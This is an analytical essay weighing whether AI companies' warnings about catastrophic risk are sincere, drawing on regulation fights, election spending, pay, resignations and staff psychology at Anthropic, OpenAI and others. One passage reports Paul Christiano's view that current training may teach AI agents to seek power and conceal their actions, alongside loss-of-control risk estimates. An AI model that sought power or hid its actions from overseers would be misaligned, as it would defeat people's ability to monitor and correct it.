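Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements, because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign. OpenAI did have some outside encouragement. It connected the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which leading AI companies accepted independent assessments.

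The episode is a fair test of Amodei's theory of a race to the top. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, matched its promise almost at once, as the theory predicts, but copied Anthropic's wording more fully than its practice.

### State laws and the companies that opposed them

Companies risk more by supporting a law that would bind them than by calling for regulation in speeches, and California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether AI developers would do so. The 2024 bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, although it could have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed it.

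OpenAI and Google opposed a bill aimed at the kind of danger the heads of their AI labs had warned about a year earlier. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that the companies spread fear in order to get regulation. It doesn't prove that the warnings were insincere, since someone can fear AI and still dislike a particular bill.

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed it, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments. The Los Angeles Times' *I got crushed* (2026) reports that by 2026 OpenAI wanted AI regulation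 to come only from the federal government.

Supporting a transparency law may commit a developer to little. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, so it can have one document for the law and another that it takes seriously. He worries that any developer could satisfy such rules only on paper.

The companies also disagreed about pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state laws. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging the Senate to pass the ban.

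### Whom the federal rules would burden

The main federal proposal of 2026 was poorly suited to regulatory capture, at least against start-ups. It began in June as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose models would face audits.

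Anthropic proposed similar limits in June. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks.

The thresholds spare small companies, but they don't remove every advantage of size. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That would be 4% of annual revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only about 0.04% for Anthropic if it sustained the pace of the 2026 quarter in which its revenue passed $11.5 billion. Such fixed costs would be hardest on companies just big enough to compete with the leaders.

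Amodei's newer proposals would hurt Anthropic more. In November he asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Mynavi News reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities could stop them from training a dangerous model or using it, even internally.

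The waiting period would most hurt the companies that gain most from their newest models. Anthropic's staff told METR that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but if they are even roughly in the right direction, a company in Anthropic's position would lose a lot of productivity by keeping its best model out of research for three months.

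Amodei also opposes two kinds of relief that would help his own company. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they obey the rules. By contrast, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offered some legal protection to developers whose models a private body had certified.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed only at laboratories that can afford large legal teams let the existing leaders write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker. His concern is reasonable, since Anthropic did help to shape the debate and slower progress at the frontier would protect a strong company's position. But a company seeking regulatory capture would have little reason to ask for a power to halt its own training, or to leave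 itself open to lawsuits and stricter state laws.

No federal law had passed by December. The safety part of the June draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. After the election, Trahan began to rework it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These changes, which Obernolte hadn't agreed to, would bring the bill closer to Amodei's position than to OpenAI's wish for federal rules alone.

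### Money in the midterm elections

In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent money on opposite sides of the argument over state AI laws. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
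| Wants | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected, early count | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores, sponsor of the RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

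Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost his primary in June. The legislature passed a version of his bill that applied only to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Leading the Future nevertheless claimed in an advertisement that his approach would "crush innovation".

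OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, and Brockman's donations are personal. The Los Angeles Times counted $25 million in donations from Brockman and his wife by June, and reported that OpenAI's global policy chief was said to have helped come up with the idea for the group. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a *New York Times* report that Brockman backed out of another $25 million donation in September, shortly after OpenAI's agents had made AI safety front-page news, but his reason is not on record.

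Brockman's donations helped to defeat a legislator who had written AI regulation, which would be odd if OpenAI's leaders were warning of extinction to win regulation. The donations fit a simpler commercial wish for few rules and a single regulator. They also suggest that not everyone at the top of OpenAI acts on the fear its chief executive has expressed.

Anthropic's money supported rules that would bind the company itself. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, it gave $40 million of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the network, had raised. The donation is consistent with sincere concern, but it was not a great sacrifice, because at its summer revenue the company took in that much within eight hours. The donation could also earn Anthropic goodwill from the legislators who will decide how to regulate it.

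### Google, Meta and xAI

If fear drove the companies' conduct, those whose leaders warn most should behave differently from the rest. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google's behaviour is closer to what one would expect from a company that will slow down only if the others do.

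Meta's lobbying is consistent with its leaders' doubts about existential risk. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state regulation of AI. Like Google, Meta is spending heavily on computing. *Tom's Hardware* reported that the two companies, together with Microsoft and Amazon, planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Delays distinguish Meta from the worried companies less clearly than one might expect, because a leader who thinks extinction unlikely can still hold back a faulty product. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had postponed a model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry had no need to slow down.

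Musk also endorsed the call, but his biggest political spending had other aims. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, about seven times what Public First spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that roughly $224 million of it went to support Republicans in Texas. That year, the Republican president was rejecting the guardrails Amodei had asked for.

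## Hiring, pay and resignations

Employees also make sacrifices when they choose one job over another or resign. If recruitment incentives explain why worried developers build AI, a company's concern about AI should attract people who share it, and pay and status should keep them there.

Amodei made the first of these claims in November 2026, when he said that many recruits had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice and had told its rivals so. He thinks people underestimate the effect on those rivals because nobody organises it. But "many" could mean a tenth of the recruits or most of them, and he heard their reasons as head of the company that had just hired them. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but notes that job candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may praise whatever they think the company values. Its rivals may then overestimate how many people the practice attracts.

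Anthropic's managers seem to doubt candidates' motives too. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, cites an Axios report that the company's interviewers now ask how candidates would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he would not be happy. Others can presumably guess the better answer, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. What people give up to join is better evidence of their motives than what they say in an interview, since they sacrifice nothing by giving the right answer.

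### Who moves where

Widely quoted figures on moves between AI companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million people. SignalFire (2026) says it uses the data to spot talent and help the companies it invests in to hire. When its reports make headlines, they therefore also advertise its services. The table gives SignalFire's 2025 figures as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported them.

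| Company | Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind in keeping staff is too small to mean much. If 200 people joined Anthropic in that period (an invented figure), chance alone could easily move its retention rate by five points in either direction. Retention also doesn't depend very closely on how concerned a company's leaders are about AI. OpenAI's rate was only three points higher than Meta's, although Altman has warned of extinction and Zuckerberg has dismissed the idea. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) names Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that set the standard for keeping engineers, though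 few people join Netflix to prevent a catastrophe.

Moves between the companies are more lopsided. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported a ratio of almost 11 to 1 for Google DeepMind. SignalFire expected part of this imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

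If the ratios compare numbers of people, the companies' sizes could explain some of the difference. If OpenAI had 3,000 employees and Anthropic 1,000, and 2% of each moved to the other every year, 60 people would move to Anthropic and 20 to OpenAI. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, even though neither company was more attractive. Ratios of 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 probably reflect a preference for Anthropic, but they don't show whether people preferred its safety practices, its models or the money they might make there.

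Reports of individual moves in 2026 mention money more than safety. *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*, a Russian article by The Insider based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel leaving Google for Anthropic in June. It says Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares and could offer new staff a chance to profit first. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI just after Google gave his project's computing power to another team. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, chose Anthropic, but a British non-compete agreement will keep him from starting before 2027. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that by August, a quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind were going to Anthropic.

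### Lower pay for a better cause

People who care about an employer's mission should be willing to accept less money to work there. Besley and Ghatak model this idea in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and this effort lowers his utility by e²/2. If the project succeeds, he receives a bonus b and, if he believes in the employer's mission, personal satisfaction worth θ. His best choice is e = b + θ, so belief in the mission motivates him in the same way as money, and the employer can get the same effort with a smaller bonus.

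How much smaller the bonus can be depends on the worker's other offers. If he has good ones, the employer has to pay a bonus of √(2(u − w)) − θ, where u is the value of his best alternative and w is his fixed wage. With u − w at 0.32 (an invented value), a worker who cares only about money needs a bonus of 0.8, while one with a θ of 0.3 needs 0.5. If rivals then raise their offers so that u − w becomes 0.405, the bonuses rise to 0.9 and 0.6, and the discount for the mission stays at 0.3.

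A frontier developer can therefore pay well and still have a sincere staff. Fore reports that Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, but one can infer little from those figures without knowing which offers the engineers turned down. Besley and Ghatak also argue that people who care about a mission often want to take part in it themselves, so donating money is a poor substitute. This would help explain why a researcher who fears AI might join a laboratory instead of earning money elsewhere and donating it to safety work.

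There is some evidence of a discount. TechRepublic notes that Amodei was unwilling to match the enormous salaries Zuckerberg was offering in 2025, yet Anthropic had the best retention figure. But that figure counts people who joined by early 2023 and stayed for two years, so it mostly predates Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025.

Turning down Meta may not have been much of a sacrifice either, because Anthropic's staff also own shares. In 2025 the company bought some of them back at a valuation of $61.5 billion. In February 2026 it was planning another sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), and by August it was aiming for $2 trillion. If the company had issued no new shares, a holding worth $1 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $5.7 million at the second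 and $32.5 million at the third. An engineer who expected this growth could have chosen Anthropic out of greed, but one who didn't may have been willing to earn less.

The shares also give people a reason to stay. McKay reports in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* that only people who had worked at Anthropic for at least two years could sell, and each could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for at most $2 million. Amodei has reportedly worried that rewards on this scale make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. This worry fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which a company that pays enough to satisfy people with no interest in its mission will attract many of them.

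Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other employees promised shares that could be worth billions, which the company said it would match. Amodei would keep about $3.1 billion of the estimated $15.5 billion fortune that Fore cites. The pledges make personal greed a less likely motive for the founders, but they don't remove the financial incentive to keep building. Someone who plans to spend his shares on preventing disaster can, in his own view, do more good if the company's value rises.

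### The safety movement's money and recruits

Some of the first money for frontier developers came from people who were already afraid of AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later the Future of Life Institute, has called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that Tallinn invested in DeepMind in 2011, a year after Peter Thiel put in $1.85 million. In 2021 Tallinn contributed $25 million to Anthropic and led its first big funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic. He was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

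Tallinn and Moskovitz both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to it, according to a *New York Times* article that Torres cites. In July 2017 the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, published a podcast about how to become an AI researcher, with Amodei as the guest. He worked at OpenAI at the time, and Alexander quotes him describing a safety team made up of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei also told the host he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate to avoid one.

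Listeners who followed this advice might have expected to make OpenAI more careful. In Alexander's account, Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that put safety first, and it usually lost to a commercial faction around Greg Brockman. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that the labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that whatever he said, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one side's recollection, but it suggests that worried recruits could bring a company a lot of talent without gaining much control over it.

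Newcomers can now enter the field through more organised routes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced safety researchers. Some of its graduates have gone on to work at frontier developers. Their careers alone don't show that the programme led them there, because applicants may already want such jobs. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one.

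Torres argues that the people who fear AGI most have done more than anyone else to speed up the race to build it, by funding the companies, helping to found them and working for them. The main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to shut down the largest computing clusters but spent years spreading the idea of AGI and co-founded the conference where Hassabis and Legg met Thiel. In 2001 he started a mailing list whose topics included strategies to speed up the arrival of self-improving AI, and Legg contributed to it. Altman has written that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing him.

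Torres shows that worried people were present when these companies began, but it is harder to show that there would have been no race without them. Google already had its own AI research team, Google Brain, when it bought DeepMind, and ordinary investors soon contributed far more than the movement had. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic was 32 times the size of the round that Tallinn led. But few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so a small sum then may have mattered more than a large one later.

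Amodei replies, as in his case for the race to the top, that Anthropic lowers the total risk even though leading speeds up the field. He and Torres could both be right, because people who brought AGI several years closer could also have made it safer. Neither estimates how much sooner AGI will come or how much safer it might be.

### Three people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though it could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander. When the terms became public that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign,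 which makes his refusal one of the clearest costly signals from any individual in the industry.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, warning that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence about AI in particular. People who grow worried about the world can also be tired of their jobs.

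The most widely read resignation came on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to the Greek news site Reporter, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. He left four months later because, although he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AGI unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

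Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so Coxon left two months too early. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He kept his shares in OpenAI, a competitor that could gain from criticism of Anthropic, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of both. His post got more than 115 million views, though he said he was leaving the industry, so the attention was less useful to him. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months and had the shares as well.

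Coxon's post, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, also gave his view of why his colleagues stay. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He told Axios that this sometimes came from excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

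Kokotajlo's reason fits the replacement argument, under which people should leave when they stop thinking their company is the safer one. Coxon's fits less well, because he still thought Anthropic was sincere but no longer believed the race was unavoidable. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

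The timing of Coxon's resignation also counts against a simple version of the claim that pay keeps worried people in place. If that version were right, they would leave just after securing their shares. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably secured theirs. Coxon left with shares still unearned, so the prospect of earning them does not hold everyone, though he already had the shares from his previous job.

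### One who stayed and one who came back

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon resigned, but kept his own job. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) infers that Hubinger accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger did not explain in his brief statement why he stays.

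Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share offering. It would have been odd marketing, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, and Hubinger, one of its senior scientists, had just written that it did not know how to control what it was trying to build. Still, an investor might like to hear that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. The post is a counterexample to Mowshowitz's claim that worried employees have to resign to talk about extinction, although a junior employee might not have dared to write it.

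Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined its non-profit board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk, on 9 September. He did not return to OpenAI's staff, though Goedecke describes him as having joined the company. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that he will also attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

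Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", though he does not think OpenAI or the industry is on track to do so. He thinks capabilities could grow extremely fast once AI can do all AI research, and that current training may teach AI agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He roughly estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, higher than in the first.

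Within two days, Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano all described an extreme danger, but Coxon left, Hubinger stayed and Christiano joined, so fear alone cannot explain their choices. Christiano thinks someone inside a company can still lower the risk, while Coxon decided that no company could do so without outside help. Christiano also oversees safety as a board member rather than building models, so he can believe the company is dangerous without contradicting himself, just as a nuclear inspector can believe a plant is dangerous.

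### Who remains, and how many leave

When people leave a company because they have lost hope in it, its staff become more hopeful on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five safety researchers give their company a 30% chance of handling the danger and five others give it 70%. The average is 50%. If three of the pessimists resign, it rises to about 59%. An outsider who compared the two averages might wrongly conclude that the staff were talking themselves into optimism.

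Resignations can also concentrate people who worry about AI risk at one company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and if most of the engineers who later followed them were also worried, the share of worried staff at OpenAI would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Coxon's description of the two companies is consistent with this, but he is only one person, and he chose to leave both.

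Anthropic has grown so fast that the motives of the people who joined matter far more to its culture than the resignations that made the news. It had roughly 1,000 employees in November 2024 and reportedly about 5,300 two years later. Even if nobody had left, 81% of the current staff would have joined in those two years.

Outsiders can't tell from those resignations how often worried employees leave, because they don't know how many employees are worried. Alexander writes that dozens of people have quit AI companies to warn about the danger or campaign against it. In a hypothetical case where 50 people had done so at companies with 15,000 employees, they would make up 0.3% of all employees, but 5% of the worried ones if only 1,000 were worried.

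The number of people who left over safety is uncertain too. If Anthropic still keeps 80% of its staff for two years, about one in ten leave each year, which is more than 500 people at its present size. Very few explain publicly why they left. Some may have left over safety and said nothing, to protect their careers or because they had signed an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused. Others may have left for more money but said they left on principle.

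Anthropic's stock market listing offers a partial test of whether unsold shares have kept employees frightened by AI risk from resigning. If so, more of them should leave once they can sell freely. Wealth alone would tempt both safety and sales staff to leave, so the company could compare departures from the two groups.

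## Interviews, psychology and earlier scientists who feared their own work

Resignations are weak evidence about the people who stay. They may have judged the risk worth taking, talked themselves into that view after they were hired, or never felt the danger they describe. Interviews with company staff and the records of earlier scientists who feared their own work can help a little to tell these cases apart.

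The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with what they do. He called this cognitive dissonance and argued that people often relieve it by changing the belief. He and James Carlsmith published the best-known test in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, and the researchers then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students who got $1 later rated the tasks +1.35 on average, while those who got $20 rated them −0.05. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie, so the better-paid students had no need to persuade themselves that the tasks had been enjoyable.

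Festinger's theory predicts that a highly paid engineer at an AI company will feel less need to play down the danger than someone who gave up a good career for the mission, because her pay already gives her an obvious reason for doing the work. But the theory is less well supported than its fame suggests. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Writing the essay did shift their opinions, but people who had felt free to refuse shifted no more than people who had not, contrary to what the theory predicts. People do seem to move towards positions they argue for, but perhaps for reasons other than the one Festinger gave.

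### Soares and Yudkowsky's account

Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the fiercest critics of AI developers, give the most detailed psychological account of them. They think greed alone is too simple an explanation, and begin with habituation. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, and a government that learned a bridge had a 10 to 25% chance of killing even one person would close it. Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25%, at least 10,000 times the engineers' limit, and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. Soares and Yudkowsky find his calm hard to understand unless his field has grown used to extreme risk.

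They also give a real example of habituation. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate barely changed for more than two decades, although researchers studied it closely. It later fell about a hundredfold, once anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards. Until then they had compared themselves with surgeons, whose complication rates were worse, and thought they were doing well. An AI researcher who puts the chance of doom at 10% could make the same mistake by comparing that with a colleague's 50%.

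The bridge comparison shows how far AI developers have departed from normal engineering standards, but habituation is only one possible reason. If a bridge engineer refuses to build, there is usually no bridge, whereas a developer who accepts the replacement argument thinks a worse bridge will open whatever he does. Bridge engineers also calculate their risks from measurements, while AI researchers mostly guess. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and that a field is more worrying if it can't calculate its risks.

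Soares and Yudkowsky add the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go better than similar ones have gone, because being used to a risk would not make anyone expect to succeed. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores specific warnings from other engineers, and puts the chance of any setback at 20%. Brilliant people can also become attached to a bad idea. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer, despite contrary evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky think the heads of AI companies are similarly attached to some grand idea that makes the engineering problems look trivial.

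They also suspect that many developers don't feel what they say. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. Their main example is Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. They find no grief or horror in it, and call this absence a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan. But the remark may well have been a joke, and we wouldn't expect a joke to express grief.

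Soares and Yudkowsky say they know that nearly all the founders had heard the argument that superintelligence would be lethal, because they spoke to many of them beforehand. In their account, the founders were therefore people who had convinced themselves that building it would be all right. This resembles selection for optimism, except that the founders' confidence comes from persuading themselves and not from chance errors in judgement. Soares and Yudkowsky write that some people in 2015 thought aligning superintelligence might be as difficult as launching rockets, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Sutskever is an awkward case for this claim, because within weeks of OpenAI's launch he warned his co-founders that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one.

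They also argue that developers have changed their excuse. Engineers now say that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, which nobody said when OpenAI began. This is only partly right, since Altman was already making the same argument about Google in May 2015.

Soares and Yudkowsky follow the passage on China with "(Or so we guess.)" and use phrases such as "we suspect" throughout. They conclude that the details hardly matter, since people have often done profitable things that later ruined them. Some of their historical examples fit poorly. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies warn that their product may not be safe. The examples are also all of people whose stories ended badly, so they cannot show how often confident inventors are wrong.

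### What the builders say

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admits most of what his critics accuse him of. In an Oxford lecture published in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) says there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think building it carries no risk. He also considers building AI one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He would probably welcome a slowdown if the world could coordinate one, but without that, he sees companies and countries competing in a way that draws attention away from the danger to humanity.

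Clark seems to have felt the danger. In a list of the ways he has used AI, he mentions talking to it in May 2025 about his stress and discomfort with what was at stake in AI development. But he says he is now struggling with how to get his mind right with living through the singularity, meaning a period of change too fast to foresee. Someone adjusting to a risk he had decided not to stop might ask himself the same question.

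Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, gave a less flattering explanation after Coxon resigned. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said developers build AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies. He also said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, that is some evidence against habituation, which predicts that people with the longest exposure to the risk should worry least. However, senior staff may have been more worried when they joined, or may know more about unreleased models.

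Olson's opinion article *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes Anthropic's own reply, from a June 2026 post. The company wrote that it would be good to slow AI's improvement of itself, but that if this let the least cautious developers catch up, it "could leave everyone less safe". Olson calls this kind of logic circular and unfalsifiable, and asks why superintelligence would be any safer if it came from Anthropic first. "Unfalsifiable" is too harsh, because outsiders can check whether Anthropic's models behave better than its rivals' and whether rivals slow down when Anthropic does, though they cannot check in advance what the company would do with a decisive lead.

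### Inside the companies

Messages that staff did not write for reporters are some of the best evidence of what they say in private. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a *New York Times* report by Isaac and Conger, describes a group chat among Anthropic workers in the week Coxon resigned. "It's what we've all been saying," one of them wrote, adding that it was now just "public-facing". This is evidence against the advertising explanation, which predicts less fear in private, but the people in that chat may have been more worried than the rest of the company.

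Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources in November. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, researchers and executives at the two companies disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and several workers doubted that management took safety seriously. People within each company disagree too much for one psychological explanation to fit the whole company.

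Accounts of the leaders' private conduct suggest real fear, though often of other people. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates a profile of Amodei from the technology publication The Information, based on interviews with investors and current and former employees. At OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He once refused to travel to China because he feared being kidnapped. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, and this concern delayed a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft for several months. GPT-3 did not reach that level, but a team that was only pretending to worry would have had little reason to delay such a large investment.

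Karen Hao interviewed about 250 people for her book *Empire of AI*, including some 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026) quotes her account of Sutskever telling his team in 2023 that they would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need physical protection, though a bunker would do very little to protect them from a superintelligence.

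Other reporters have described how Anthropic keeps its staff convinced. *The Washington Post* spoke to more than ten current and former employees, and Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD* summarises its report in Vietnamese. Even applicants for administrative jobs had a culture interview, and one applicant had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. Amodei talks to the whole company twice a month about AI, politics and the future. After rejecting one candidate, a recruiter joked that the interview had tested willingness to join the "cult". According to The Week, a news digest, a former employee told the *Post* that many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit and so think it responsible for the company to gain more power.

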